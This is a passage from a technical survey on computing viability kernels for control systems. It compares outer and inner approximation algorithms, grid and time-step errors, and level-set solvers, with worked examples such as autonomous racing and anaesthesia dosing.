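3. By a theorem of Filippov, every trajectory from a nearby point stays within e^(Lt) times the initial distance of some trajectory from x. If it starts within εt/(8e^(Lt)) of x, it is still at least εt/8 outside K at time t.

Every trajectory that starts in this ball therefore leaves K, so no point of the ball is in the kernel. When K is convex, t can be ε/(2LM), which makes the radius

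ε²/(16LM) · e^(-ε/(2M)).

Halving the violation roughly quarters this radius, so progress is slow near the kernel. Frankowska and Quincampoix apply the formula to a ball-shaped K with the dynamics of the running example. On the interval [-1, 1], their method takes well over a hundred rounds to reduce the half-width to 0.6, whereas the larger ball takes four.

| Round | Ball of radius a/(M + L) | Ball of Frankowska and Quincampoix | Time steps of 0.1 (next subsection) |
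|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.991 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.983 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.974 | 0.894 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.575 |

Frankowska and Quincampoix prove that the intersection of all their sets equals the viability kernel. They assume that K is closed and that F is Lipschitz, has nonempty, compact and convex values, and is bounded on K. If K is also compact and the kernel is empty, some round produces the empty set. Finitely many rounds are therefore enough to prove that no state of K is safe, but in general not to compute a nonempty kernel exactly.

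The shape of the sets makes the algorithm hard to carry out in practice. After one round the boundary consists of pieces of spheres, and the next round needs the normals at every boundary point. Frankowska and Quincampoix avoid this when K is compact and convex and F has a convex graph, as in a linear system with a convex control set. The kernel is then convex too, so the algorithm may take the convex hull after each round. It also needs to test only the extreme points, which are those that do not lie between two other points of the set. For the square with velocity x + u and |u| ≤ 1, only the four corners fail at first, but repeatedly trimming corners leads to the unit disc. If K is a polyhedron, the set remains a polyhedron after each round, but each trimmed corner creates several new corners. A cube can go from 8 corners to 24 in one round.

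### Replacing time by steps

Patrick Saint-Pierre published the other kind of algorithm in 1994, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues extended it to games in the same year. Choose a time step τ and let G(x) be a set that contains every state the system can reach from x after time τ. Start with K0 = K and compute

K(n+1) = the states x in K(n) for which G(x) contains a point of K(n).

The intersection of these sets is the largest set in which every state has a successor in the set.

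The set G(x) has to be large enough. Following a velocity v from F(x) for a time τ leads to x + τv, but the velocity changes along the way. After a time s the state has moved by at most Ms, so its velocity is within LMs of F(x). Adding up this error from s = 0 to s = τ gives MLτ²/2. The set

G(x) = x + τF(x) + a ball of radius **MLτ²/2**

therefore contains every true successor. The ball is the inflation.

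With this inflation, the algorithm never removes a state of the kernel. From such a state, some trajectory stays in the kernel forever. If we record its position every τ time units, all the positions are in the kernel and G of each one contains the next, so no round removes any of them.

In the running example with τ = 0.1, the inflation is 0.0075. The innermost successor of a state x > 1/2 is x + 0.1(x - 0.5) - 0.0075, or 1.1x - 0.0575. A state survives if this is at most the current half-width, so each new half-width is the old one plus 0.0575, divided by 1.1. The half-widths 1, 0.961, 0.926, ... tend to 0.575 and come within 0.001 of it after 64 rounds, while the true half-width is 0.5.

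The gap arises because an inflation of 0.0075 per step of 0.1 acts like an additional control of size 0.075 that always helps the controller. The algorithm therefore computes the kernel for a controller that can push with strength 0.575, when the real one has only 0.5. For a step τ the limit is 0.5 + 0.75τ, which approaches the true value of 0.5 as τ shrinks. Smaller steps need more rounds, about 620 for τ = 0.01.

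Omitting the inflation would give exactly 0.5 here, but it can fail badly elsewhere. When the state circles the origin, a straight step along the tangent ends further from the origin by a factor of √(1 + τ²). Without inflation, repeated steps carry every state except the origin out of the square, so the algorithm removes the entire unit disc apart from its centre.

The derivation also requires convex velocity sets, because it treats the average velocity over a step as a member of an enlarged F(x). For example, suppose the velocity is either -1 or +1, and let K = [0, 0.05]. The state can stay in K forever by switching between the two velocities. The velocities do not depend on the state, so L = 0 and the inflation is zero. With τ = 0.1, the only successors of x are x - 0.1 and x + 0.1, both outside K, so the algorithm wrongly returns the empty set. Replacing the two velocities with the interval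 [-1, 1] restores the guarantee.

### The same algorithm against a disturbance

With a disturbance, a round keeps a state only if the inflated successor set G(x, d) contains a point of the current set for **every** d. In the running example, a disturbance of at most 0.1 raises M to 1.6 and the inflation to 0.008. The worst disturbance leaves the controller a net inward push of 0.4. For τ = 0.1, the computed sets shrink to a half-width of 0.48, compared with 0.4 for the true kernel.

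A program cannot test infinitely many values of d. Cardaliaguet and colleagues let it test a finite sample in each round, and prove that the sets still converge to the discrete kernel if the samples fill out D over the rounds. Leaving out a value of d can only keep states that should have been removed, so any error from sampling makes the set too large. If the program tested only d = 0 in the example, the limit would be 0.58 instead of 0.48.

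Their proof also shows that if the algorithm removes a state in round n, an opponent can force that state out of K within n steps. For some disturbance value, all the state's successors lie outside the set that remained before that round. Each successor therefore either lies outside K or was removed in an earlier round, so the round number falls with every step. In the undisturbed running example, the algorithm removes the state 0.93 in the second round, and even under full inward control this state leaves K before time 0.2.

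### From sets to grid points

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that the algorithm cannot be implemented in this form because it operates on arbitrary sets. A computer can work with a finite grid instead, but the true successor of a state then usually lies between grid points.

Suppose that every point of the state space is within α of a grid point. Take a kernel state x, a successor y that is also in the kernel, and grid points x' and y' within α of them. Moving from x to x' shifts the successor set by at most (1 + τL)α, and moving from y to y' adds another α. To be sure that y' counts as a successor of x', the program must enlarge the inflation by

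**(2 + τL)α**.

The algorithm must also start from all grid points within α of K, not only those inside K. Every grid point within α of the kernel then survives, so the balls of radius α around the surviving grid points cover the kernel.

If K is bounded, the grid is finite, and the program must stop after finitely many rounds because each round except the last removes at least one point. When a round removes nothing, every remaining grid point has a successor among the remaining points under the inflated dynamics, so a trajectory can stay among them forever. Further rounds would change nothing, whereas a finite-horizon computation that has levelled off may still change over a longer horizon. The remaining error comes from the inflation and the grid.

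In the running example, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.001 add 0.0021 to the inflation and move the limit from 0.575 to 0.596. In general the limit is

0.5 + 0.75τ + (2 + τ)α/τ.

The last term grows when τ shrinks, because every step adds a grid error and smaller steps mean more of them per unit of time. With α fixed at 0.001:

| Time step τ | Excess due to time step | Excess due to grid | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
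| 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.661 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.021 | 0.596 |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.579 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.201 | 0.709 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.001 | 1 (the program removes nothing) |

Refining the time step τ without refining the grid eventually makes the result less accurate. For convergence, the grid spacing α must shrink faster than τ, so that α/τ tends to zero. The best time step for a given grid is about √(2α/0.75), where the two errors are equal and add up to about 2√(1.5α). Halving the total error therefore requires a grid four times finer along every axis.

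The right time step also depends on the speed of the system. If the velocity is 0.01(x + u), a step of 10 causes the same time-step error as a step of 0.1 in the original system. If the step stayed at 0.1, the grid error would mask the slow outward motion, and with α = 0.001 the program would again remove nothing.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Cardaliaguet and colleagues assume that f is bounded and Lipschitz, that the velocity set F(x, d) is convex for each d, and that K is closed. They first prove that the discrete kernels tend to the discriminating kernel as τ tends to zero. They then prove the same for the kernels computed on grids, provided that α is at most of the order of τ². Choosing α proportional to τ² more than satisfies the condition found in the running example.

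The containment already shown is one half of the proof. The other half starts with a sequence of states that survive at smaller and smaller τ and converge to some point. Each state has an infinite sequence of surviving successors. Joining these successors by straight lines gives paths whose velocities lie in slightly enlarged velocity sets, and a subsequence of these paths converges to a true trajectory. This trajectory stays in the limit set, so the limit point belongs to the kernel. Some doomed states may therefore survive at each positive τ, but no single doomed state survives for all small τ.

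In *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995) weaken the Lipschitz condition to a Hölder condition, which lets velocities change in proportion to a power of the distance between states, such as its square root. For example, the outflow speed of a draining tank is proportional to the square root of the water level. In the square-root case, the radius of the inflation ball is proportional to τ^1.5 instead of τ², so the error divided by the step length shrinks only like √τ.

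None of these theorems gives a convergence rate. In the running example the error is 0.75τ when there is no grid, so halving the time step halves the error. Rieger's *Shadowing and the Viability Kernel Algorithm* proves linear convergence for a certain class of systems. The proof uses shadowing, the property that every approximate trajectory with small errors has a true trajectory near it. A surviving state has an approximate trajectory that stays in K, so a true trajectory stays close to K.

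Staying close to K is weaker than staying in it, and the difference can be large. Böhm (2016), in *The viability kernel algorithm*, presents several examples in which enlarging K slightly changes the kernel by an amount that is not proportional to the enlargement. A simple case has x' = 0, y' = -y and K = {y ≥ x²}. Since y tends to zero, only states with x = 0 can stay in K, and the kernel is a half-line. If the constraint is relaxed to y ≥ x² - 0.0001, every state of the new set with |x| ≤ 0.01 can stay. Relaxing the constraint by 0.0001 therefore widens the kernel by 0.01 on each side, a hundred times as much. Böhm also gives a condition that rules out such disproportionate changes, but calls it rather restrictive.

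### What "from outside" means for safety

If a correctly inflated computation removes a state, that state is outside the kernel, at any resolution. A state that remains may be safe, or the computation may have been too coarse or too short to remove it. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses Saint-Pierre's algorithm to classify the states of environmental models and notes that the result generally includes points outside the kernel.

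In the running example with τ = 0.1, the algorithm never removes the doomed state 0.55, even without a grid error. With a grid error of α = 0.001, no choice of τ removes it, since the limit never falls below about 0.578. Bringing the limit below 0.55 requires a grid error of about 0.0004 and a time step near 0.033.

The algorithm can also keep states that are obviously not viable. For the vehicle braking before a wall at p = 1, suppose K also limits the speed to 2. Then M = √5 and L = 1, and for τ = 0.1 the inflation is about 0.011. A vehicle at the wall with a forward speed of 0.11 moves 0.011 further in one step, and the inflation can cancel this motion. The algorithm therefore never removes this state, although a real vehicle would cross the wall at once.

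A safety filter that uses an outer approximation as its safe region would intervene too late, because the set can include states outside the kernel. Stopping early or using a coarser grid makes the set larger. Guaranteeing that every state in the set is safe requires a different construction, which treats numerical error as working against the controller. Outer approximations are still useful for showing that a state cannot be kept safe, or that a design has no safe states.

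The algorithm errs in the same direction when it computes value functions. Aubin and Frankowska apply it to the epigraph of a cost function. Removing points from an epigraph raises its lower edge, so they obtain the value function of the discretised problem as the supremum of an increasing sequence of functions. If the algorithm stops early, the function is too low. For the safety value V, the set where V ≤ 0 is then too large, as it is when value iteration starts from g and stops early.

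### When the result is on neither side

The guarantee depends on every part of the inflation, and some published versions change a part of it. The racing paper starts from the grid points inside K, without the additional margin of α. If K is narrower than the gap between grid points, it may contain none of them, and the program then returns the empty set even if the system can stay at rest at every state of K. The paper describes its result as an inner approximation, but only relative to the extended (inflated) dynamics. The kernel of those dynamics contains states from which the real car cannot avoid leaving K, so the computed set may contain them too.

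*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that, at a finite grid resolution, a computed kernel may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it, and may include unsafe states.

Leaving out the inflation easily produces this outcome. The two examples here use τ = 0.1 and a grid with spacing 0.001, and round each successor to the nearest grid point. In the running example, full inward control at 0.504 still lets the state drift outwards to 0.5044, which rounds back to 0.504, so in the computation this doomed state can stay where it is. In the circling system, each step increases the distance from the origin by 0.5 per cent. At any distance above 0.15 this exceeds the rounding error, so the program rejects safe states such as (0.5, 0). If the two systems run side by side as one system with three state variables,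 the computed set contains doomed states and omits safe ones.

Similarly, if the constant M or L is too small, the inflation no longer covers every true successor, and the program may remove part of the kernel. If they are too large, the computed set still contains the kernel but fits it more loosely.

### Cost, refinement and software

The amount of computation depends on the number of grid points and the number of successors of each. In the running example, α = 0.001 corresponds to about 1,000 grid points across K. Each point's inflated successor set is about 0.12 wide and contains about 60 grid points. Three independent copies of the system would need a billion grid points with more than 200,000 successors each, or about 200 trillion pairs. *From lakes and glades* identifies computing and storing successors as the step that rapidly becomes heavy in higher dimensions. Aubin and Frankowska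 reported in 1995 that the early programs ran on personal computers for small dimensions.

Most of these grid points lie deep inside the kernel or far outside it, where a coarse grid would be enough. *Viabilitree*, a software framework by Alvarez, Reuillon and de Aldama, therefore stores the set in a kd-tree, which repeatedly splits the state space into smaller boxes. It uses active learning, meaning that the program chooses which points to test. With 1,000 divisions along each of three axes, a surface crosses on the order of a million of the billion boxes. Refining only near the boundary makes this resolution practical, but the number of boundary boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension.

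The framework's developers prove convergence and compare its results with kernels known from formulas. *From lakes and glades* mentions a related approach that trains a classifier on the surviving and removed grid points and uses the classifier's boundary as the edge of the set. This describes the set compactly, without a huge list of points. However, the fitted boundary can fall on either side of the true one between the tested points, so the set is not guaranteed to contain the kernel unless the program adds a margin.

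Another tool, *ViabKer*, uses interval methods, which calculate with boxes of states and enclose all numerical errors, including rounding errors. Its developers later removed the user interface to improve performance and handle higher-dimensional problems.

Some methods for linear systems avoid the grid. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) mentions exact polyhedral methods for discrete-time linear systems and an earlier method that describes the kernel with pieces of ellipsoids. The ellipsoidal method scales to more dimensions, but its accuracy degrades rapidly as the horizon grows, which is a serious drawback when the kernel is supposed to keep the system safe indefinitely.

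## How can a computation guarantee that every state it returns is safe?

A computation returns only safe states if it counts every numerical error against the controller. The result is an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the kernel. The algorithms in the previous section count errors in the controller's favour, so they can prove that a state is unsafe but not that it is safe. Inner approximations leave out some safe states, and occasionally all of them.

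### Giving the error to the opponent

In the running example, the velocity is x + u, with |u| ≤ 1/2. For a time step of τ = 0.1, the outer algorithm lets the controller choose the most helpful error of up to 0.0075, the size of the inflation. An inner approximation instead keeps a state x only if some control u puts the whole ball of possible errors around x + τf(x, u) inside the current set.

At the right end of the interval, the worst error is now outward, so under full inward control the outermost possible successor of x is 1.1x - 0.0425. The half-width falls from 1 to 0.948, 0.900 and 0.857, and tends to 0.425. This limit is the half-width of the kernel for a controller that faces a disturbance of size 0.075. The outer computation gave 0.575, so the two results bracket the true value, 0.5. We can be certain that states up to 0.425 are safe and states beyond 0.575 are unsafe. With this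 time step, we cannot classify the states in between, such as 0.45, which is safe, and 0.55, which is unsafe.

The limit set is sound because, from any state in it, the controller can hold for time τ the control that passed the test, and the true state will then be in the ball and therefore in the set again. The controller can repeat this forever. The velocity sets need not be convex, because the controller never has to mix velocities within a step. The procedure also suits a digital controller, which holds its output between samples.

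The program must keep removing states until a round removes none, which eventually happens on a finite grid. Unlike an outer approximation, an inner approximation found this way is not valid before then. After three rounds, for example, the half-width is 0.857 and the set still contains many states from which failure is unavoidable.

A grid adds its own error. If every state is within α of a grid point, the program must also require that all grid points within a further (2 + τL)α of the ball survive, where L is the Lipschitz constant. This is the same amount that the outer algorithm adds in the controller's favour. With α = 0.001, the running example gives:

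| Time step τ | Inner half-width | Outer half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | Empty set | 1 (nothing removed) |

In this example, refining the grid and the time step together makes both the inner and outer approximations converge to the kernel, but this does not happen for every system. Suppose the state circles the origin and K is a square, so that the kernel is a disc. No control can pull the state back inwards, so even a tiny error, repeated at every step, eventually pushes it out of the square. The inner approximation is then empty at every resolution, although the outer one converges to the disc. An inner approximation can only contain states that the controller could also keep safe against some small disturbance.

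### Grid error as a disturbance in autonomous racing

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, by Alexander Liniger and John Lygeros, applies this idea to 1:43-scale model cars. A path planner joins segments that each last 0.16 seconds. During each segment, the car keeps its forward, sideways and turning velocities constant, using one of 129 combinations. The state is the car's two position coordinates, its heading and its current combination, and the control selects the next combination.

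The planner's model gives the exact next state from any grid point, so the only error comes from the grid. If the car is within r of a grid point, its next state is within Lr of that grid point's next state, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. Liniger and Lygeros treat this difference as a disturbance and compute the discriminating kernel. On their coarser grid, r is 0.02 (in metres and radians). For a car driving straight at 2 metres per second, the disturbance is about 2.6 centimetres per step, on a track 37 centimetres wide.

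The paper's modified algorithm also accounts for disturbance values that the program cannot test. For each tested value, it finds the box of neighbouring values that lead to the same grid point. It keeps a state only if the boxes that the controller can counter cover the whole range of disturbances. To save time, it uses only the largest box for each tested value and checks that neighbouring boxes overlap. This shortcut may remove more states but cannot add any. The method requires a square grid and a finite set of controls.

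The paper claims that every state in the cell around a surviving grid point has a control that leads back into the kernel's cells. The proof has a gap because a discriminating kernel assumes that the controller knows the error before choosing a control, but here the error depends on the control chosen.

For a counterexample, let the next state be u·max(1, 2|x| - 1), where u is -1 or +1, and let K = [-1.2, 1.2]. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so with r = 0.1 the disturbance lies between -0.2 and 0.2. From any state in [-1, 1], the next state is -1 or +1 plus the disturbance. The controller can choose -1 when the disturbance is positive and +1 when it is negative, so [-1, 1] is the discriminating kernel. The state 1.1 is within 0.1 of this kernel, but its next state is -1.2 or 1.2, and the state after that is outside K. The error at 1.1 is +0.2 for u = +1 and -0.2 for u = -1, so it points outwards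 for either control.

The leadership kernel closes the gap because it requires a single control that works against every error. Liniger and Lygeros note that this variant gives an inner approximation without the box test. It is also more conservative, and in the example it is empty.

The simulation ran each planner for 10,000 time steps, or about 23 laps. A violation is a time step in which the car is outside the track constraints.

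| Set used by the planner | Mean lap time | Violations | Time to compute the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.77 s | 10 | None |
| Viability kernel, coarse grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 5 hours |
| Viability kernel, fine grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 12 hours |
| Discriminating kernel, coarse grid | 8.60 s | 1 | 44 hours |
| Discriminating kernel, fine grid | 8.41 s | 6 | 110 hours |

The grids had about 66 million and 157 million points. Using either kernel cut the median planning time during the race from 44 milliseconds to about 1 millisecond, because the planner no longer had to examine paths that lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

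With real cars on the coarse grid, the viability kernel led to 42 violations in 200 seconds and the discriminating kernel to 46, so the violation counts do not show a safety benefit from the discriminating kernel. Liniger and Lygeros still conclude that it leads to a safer driving style, and the car did brake earlier before curves. They attribute the increase in violations over the simulations mainly to differences between the real car and the model, which the grid-error disturbance was not meant to cover.

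The extra caution also made the kernel smaller. With obstacles on the track, the planner using the ordinary viability kernel got through both layouts. In one layout, the discriminating kernel was empty, partly because the planning model has no way to stop the car. In the other, the mean lap time was 9.27 seconds with the discriminating kernel, compared with 9.07 seconds with the viability kernel.

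### Approximating the unsafe set from outside

An outer approximation of the unsafe set contains every unsafe state, so any state outside it is safe. *Guaranteed Overapproximations of Unsafe Sets for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Bayen, Crück and Tomlin, 2002) uses this approach, solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a viability algorithm that computes the opponent's kernel.

The construction adds a clock z to the state x, and the clock shows the time left and runs down at rate 1. The opponent wins if x enters the unsafe set before the clock reaches zero, that is, if the opponent keeps the pair (x, z) in the region z ≥ 0 until x enters. The pairs from which the opponent can force a win form a kernel, with the opponent in the controller's usual role. This kernel is the epigraph of the function that gives, for each x, the shortest time in which the opponent can force entry.

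The set-valued algorithm encloses this kernel from outside, so numerical errors can now only add to the states from which the opponent appears able to win. The computed set's slice at z = T contains the backward reachable tube for the horizon T, so every state outside the slice is safe for at least time T.

Overapproximating the unsafe set amounts to underapproximating the safe one. There is therefore no contradiction when Mitchell (2008) says in lecture slides that viability schemes guarantee an overapproximation and Mitchell (2015) says that they guarantee an underapproximation.

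A computation with a finite horizon T guarantees safety only up to time T. In the running example, with steps of 0.1 and numerical error that favors the opponent, a horizon of 1 leaves states up to 0.647 outside the computed unsafe set. All of them can stay in K for one time unit, since the exact limit is 0.684, but those above 0.5 must eventually leave. With a horizon of 3, the computed limit is 0.458, which lies inside the infinite-horizon kernel only because the numerical error outweighs the effect of the short horizon, and the method does not guarantee that it will.

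Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, follow the same rule. They compute an outer approximation of the states that cannot avoid an obstacle, and an inner approximation of the states that the controller can steer to a goal despite the disturbance. Their algorithms work with linear systems over a finite horizon and can handle well over a hundred state variables. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) bounds the value function from above and below, and belongs with the level-set methods in the next section.

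### Motion between time steps

To rule out violations between time steps, Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, shrink K before the computation starts. If M bounds the speed and ρ is the time step, they keep only the states that are at least

**ρM**

from the edge of K. A state in this smaller set cannot reach the edge before the next time step. This operation is called erosion.

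The computation then repeats K(n+1) = K0 ∩ Reach(K(n)), where K0 is the eroded set and Reach(S) contains the states that some control can bring into S after exactly one time step. Maidens and colleagues prove that every state in K(n) can stay in K until time nρ. The proof joins the controls of the individual steps and uses the speed bound to show that the state stays in K during each step. An erosion of ρM/2 would be enough for this argument, because the state starts and ends each step in the eroded set and can get at most ρM/2 away from it in between.

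With erosion, a finite-horizon computation still guarantees safety only up to that horizon. In the running example M is 1.5, so a time step of 0.1 shrinks K to [-0.85, 0.85]. With exact reachable sets, the computed set has half-width 0.5 + 0.35e^(-T) after time T. At T = 1 this is 0.629, compared with 0.684 for the true finite-horizon kernel, so the computed set still contains the doomed state 0.55. As before, the guarantee has no time limit once two successive sets are equal.

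How many safe states erosion removes depends on where the kernel lies. In the running example, the sets still tend to the exact kernel because its boundary is far from the edge of K. For the vehicle braking before a wall at p = 1, with speeds up to 2, M is about 2.24. A time step of 0.1 therefore moves the wall back to 0.78, so the computation rejects a vehicle parked any closer to the wall, even though it could stay there. If K has no interior, such as a line in the plane, erosion removes everything. Maidens and colleagues prove that as ρ shrinks, the approximations together include every state that can stay in the interior of K over the chosen horizon.

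A computation that covers the motion between steps may still rely on a control signal that a digital controller cannot produce. Mitchell points out that the best signal in continuous time often jumps between extreme values at places that are hard to predict. A sampled-data analysis addresses this by letting the physical system move continuously while the control changes only at fixed instants. As Mitchell describes it, the algorithm treats the control as an extra part of the state that stays constant between samples. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014) compute tight inner and outer approximations of the kernel for high-dimensional linear systems under this sampled-data model.

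### Growing a safe set from inside

A program can start with a small viable set and enlarge it, as value iteration can, instead of removing states from K. Every state the program returns is then safe, no matter when it stops.

*Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) uses interval arithmetic to guarantee that every returned state is safe. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so it can enclose all trajectories that start in a given box of states.

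The first stage searches for viable ellipses. The program approximates the dynamics by a linear system around a point where the system can rest, then finds a quadratic function V that decreases along the linear system's trajectories. It then checks whether, at every point of the curve V = 0, some control u satisfies ⟨∇V, f(x, u)⟩ < 0 for the true dynamics f. If so, and if the whole ellipse V ≤ 0 lies in K, the ellipse belongs to the kernel.

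The second stage divides the rest of K into boxes and examines each one:

- If a randomly chosen control keeps every trajectory from the box in K and brings all of them into the inner set after a fixed time, the box joins the inner set.
- If all trajectories from the box, under every possible control, end outside K or in boxes that the program has already rejected, the program rejects the box.
- Otherwise, the program splits the box in two and tries again.

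An unlucky choice of control can leave a box undecided but cannot cause a wrong answer. When the program stops, the inner set contains only safe states, and the rejected boxes contain only doomed ones. The undecided boxes lie between the two.

Monnet and colleagues test this on a car in a hilly landscape with a cliff at each end. The car's position must stay between 0 and 12 and its speed between -6 and 6. Its engine is too weak to overcome gravity on the steeper slopes. The program found the ellipses in 10 seconds and took another 83 minutes to grow them, with a precision of 0.1. The software, a forerunner of *ViabKer*, handles problems with two state variables.

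Some systems cannot satisfy the strict inequality in the first stage. For the state that circles the origin, no suitable V exists, because the flow preserves area and so cannot point inwards all the way around a bounded region. The second stage then has no ellipse to start from, and the inner set stays empty although the kernel is a disc. Rejecting boxes still works, because it doesn't depend on the ellipses. The method also misses any part of the kernel from which the controller cannot reach an ellipse.

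These guarantees assume that the equations of motion are known. When a neural network supplies these equations or computes the control, the intervals must also enclose the network's output, as a later section explains.

### Linear systems with many state variables

For a linear system with convex constraints, a program can describe the sets with formulas instead of a grid. It needs only three operations: adding two sets (taking every sum of a point from one and a point from the other), transforming a set by a matrix, and intersecting two sets. Maidens and colleagues compare three ways of describing the sets, which differ in how well they suit these operations.

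A polytope, a body with flat faces, remains a polytope under all three operations, so the calculation is exact. For a two-variable system in which the control sets the acceleration, the sets stopped changing within 16 steps, so the result is the infinite-horizon kernel of the discrete-time model. However, the number of corners can multiply at each step, and the method became infeasible beyond four dimensions.

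An ellipsoid can be stored as a centre and a matrix, however many steps the computation takes. But the sum or intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the program has to replace it with an ellipsoid that fits inside it. Every state in the result is still safe, but each replacement leaves out some safe states. The losses can be large, since even the biggest ellipse inside a square leaves out 21 per cent of its area.

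For each of several directions, the support-vector method solves a convex optimisation problem to find the point of the kernel furthest in that direction. Since the kernel is convex, it contains the convex hull of these points, which is therefore an inner approximation. The same calculation gives a flat surface that touches the kernel at each point, and these surfaces enclose an outer approximation.

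Both approximations are exact in the chosen directions but can be poor elsewhere. In their timing tests, Maidens and colleagues use both directions along each state variable's axis, which makes 40 directions in 20 dimensions. If the kernel were a 20-dimensional ball, the inner approximation would reach its surface along the axes but only 22 per cent of the way to it along a diagonal.

Maidens and colleagues apply the support-vector method to the anaesthetic propofol, with a six-variable model of an 11-year-old child during a 90-minute operation. The drug concentrations must stay within bounds, and the pump has a maximum rate. The calculation shows that a patient who starts with too little of the drug in the slowly absorbing tissues cannot be kept within the bounds. This supports giving a large initial dose before limiting the rate. An anaesthesia system could also sound an alarm and switch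 to a fallback mode when the patient's state leaves the kernel. A finite horizon is enough here because the operation ends, but the guarantee covers only the instants of the discrete-time model, which are 15 seconds apart.

The following table compares costs. The run times come from different computers and problems, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Method | Dynamics | Variables in the example | Run time | Safe states lost |
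|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with error as disturbance | Nonlinear, finitely many controls | 4 | 44 to 110 hours | All of them in one obstacle layout |
| Interval boxes | Nonlinear | 2 | 83 minutes | Undecided boxes, and parts that cannot reach an ellipse |
| Polytopes | Linear | 2 | 1.65 seconds | None in discrete time |
| Ellipsoids | Linear | 2 | 105 to 280 seconds | Some at each sum and intersection |
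| Support vectors | Linear | 20 | 425 seconds | Those between the chosen directions |

The ellipsoidal method has handled larger systems than the one in the table. Mitchell mentions a discriminating kernel for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. In experiments, the run time of the ellipsoidal method grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, and that of the support-vector method roughly with the square. The ellipsoidal method is less accurate, but Mitchell's group was working mostly on it in 2015. It can handle continuous time, account for disturbances and produce a control law, and the support-vector method could do none of these at the time.

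Another way to avoid a large grid is to split the system into smaller ones and combine their kernels. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (Kaynama and Oishi, 2013) shows that this can unintentionally give an outer approximation. Its example has two state variables with velocities x1 + u and x2 - u, a control u between -1 and 1, and the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1 as K. Taken separately, each variable can stay in [-1, 1] forever, so combining the two kernels gives the whole square. But at the corner (1, 1), keeping x1 in [-1, 1] requires u = -1 and keeping x2 there requires u = +1, so no control keeps the state in K.

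The true kernel is only the diagonal from (-1, 1) to (1, -1). Whatever the control, the rate of change of x1 + x2 equals the sum itself, so any nonzero sum grows in magnitude until the state leaves the square. Almost every state that the combined computation accepts will therefore eventually leave. Kaynama and Oishi prove that the combination is exact if the subsystems do not influence each other, each has its own independent control, and K constrains each of them separately. For some systems without this structure, particularly those with a fast and a slow part, they find a change of coordinates that makes a conservative split possible, and they demonstrate it on an example with six variables.

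## What do level-set methods guarantee on a finite grid?

A level-set method approximates the value function V at the points of a grid and takes the region where the approximation is at most zero as the safe set. The error can have either sign, so the computed set may include unsafe states, leave out safe ones, or both. Convergence proofs don't rule this out, because they concern the limit as the grid spacing tends to zero. A computation on a finite grid gives a guarantee only if it bounds the error in every cell in the direction the guarantee requires.

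### How a solver advances the value function

Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe the standard recipe. In the sign convention used here, it has six steps:

1. Store g at every grid point. This is V for a horizon of zero.
2. At every grid point, estimate the slope of V from the left and from the right along each axis. The usual method, fifth-order WENO, combines values from six neighbouring cells and gives little weight to those on the far side of a kink.
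3. Compute the Hamiltonian from the average of the two slopes. Then add α/2 times the right slope minus the left slope, where α bounds the speed of the system. This smoothing term, called Lax-Friedrichs dissipation, keeps the computation stable.
4. Advance V by a short time step. Weekly and Bayen limit the step so that no velocity crosses more than 0.75 of a cell, and they evaluate the slopes three times per step.
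5. Keep the larger of the old and new values, since V cannot fall as the horizon grows.
6. Repeat until the horizon is reached or V hardly changes. Then find the zero level by interpolating between neighbouring grid points where V has opposite signs.

Their program solves a standard three-dimensional pursuit game between two aircraft in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, so a robot could recompute its safe set while moving. With 51 grid points per axis, the number of cells in the unsafe set is within 0.04 per cent of the number in a reference solution. This is good evidence that the program implements the scheme correctly, but weak evidence that the discretisation error is small, because the reference solver discretises the equation in nearly the same way.

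### Where the errors come from

The smoothing term raises V at kinks where the slope of V increases and lowers V at kinks where the slope decreases. In the running example, with velocity x + u, |u| ≤ 1/2 and g(x) = |x| - 1, the slope increases at every kink, so smoothing raises V and shrinks the safe set. Near a narrow obstacle, smoothing can enlarge it.

Suppose a current can push an unpowered boat in either direction at a speed of up to 1, and an obstacle covers the points with |x| < 0.02. Over a horizon of 1, the boat is safe only if |x| ≥ 1.02. With a grid spacing of 0.01 and time steps of 0.005, each step of the simplest, first-order solver replaces the value at a grid point with the average of that value and the larger of the two neighbouring values. After 200 steps, the computed boundary of the safe set is at 0.982, almost four cells too close to the obstacle. A boat at 1.00 therefore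 counts as safe, although the current can carry it to the obstacle within 0.98 time units. WENO smooths much less, but it doesn't guarantee the sign of the remaining error.

The edge of the grid is another source of error, because the solver uses values beyond it to compute slopes there. Suppose the grid for the running example covers exactly K = [-1, 1], and the program treats V as constant beyond each end. V then remains zero at the two end points and cannot become positive between them, so the program accepts all of K. Mitchell and colleagues extrapolate linearly away from zero instead, which gives the right values in this example. A grid that extends well beyond K would also work.

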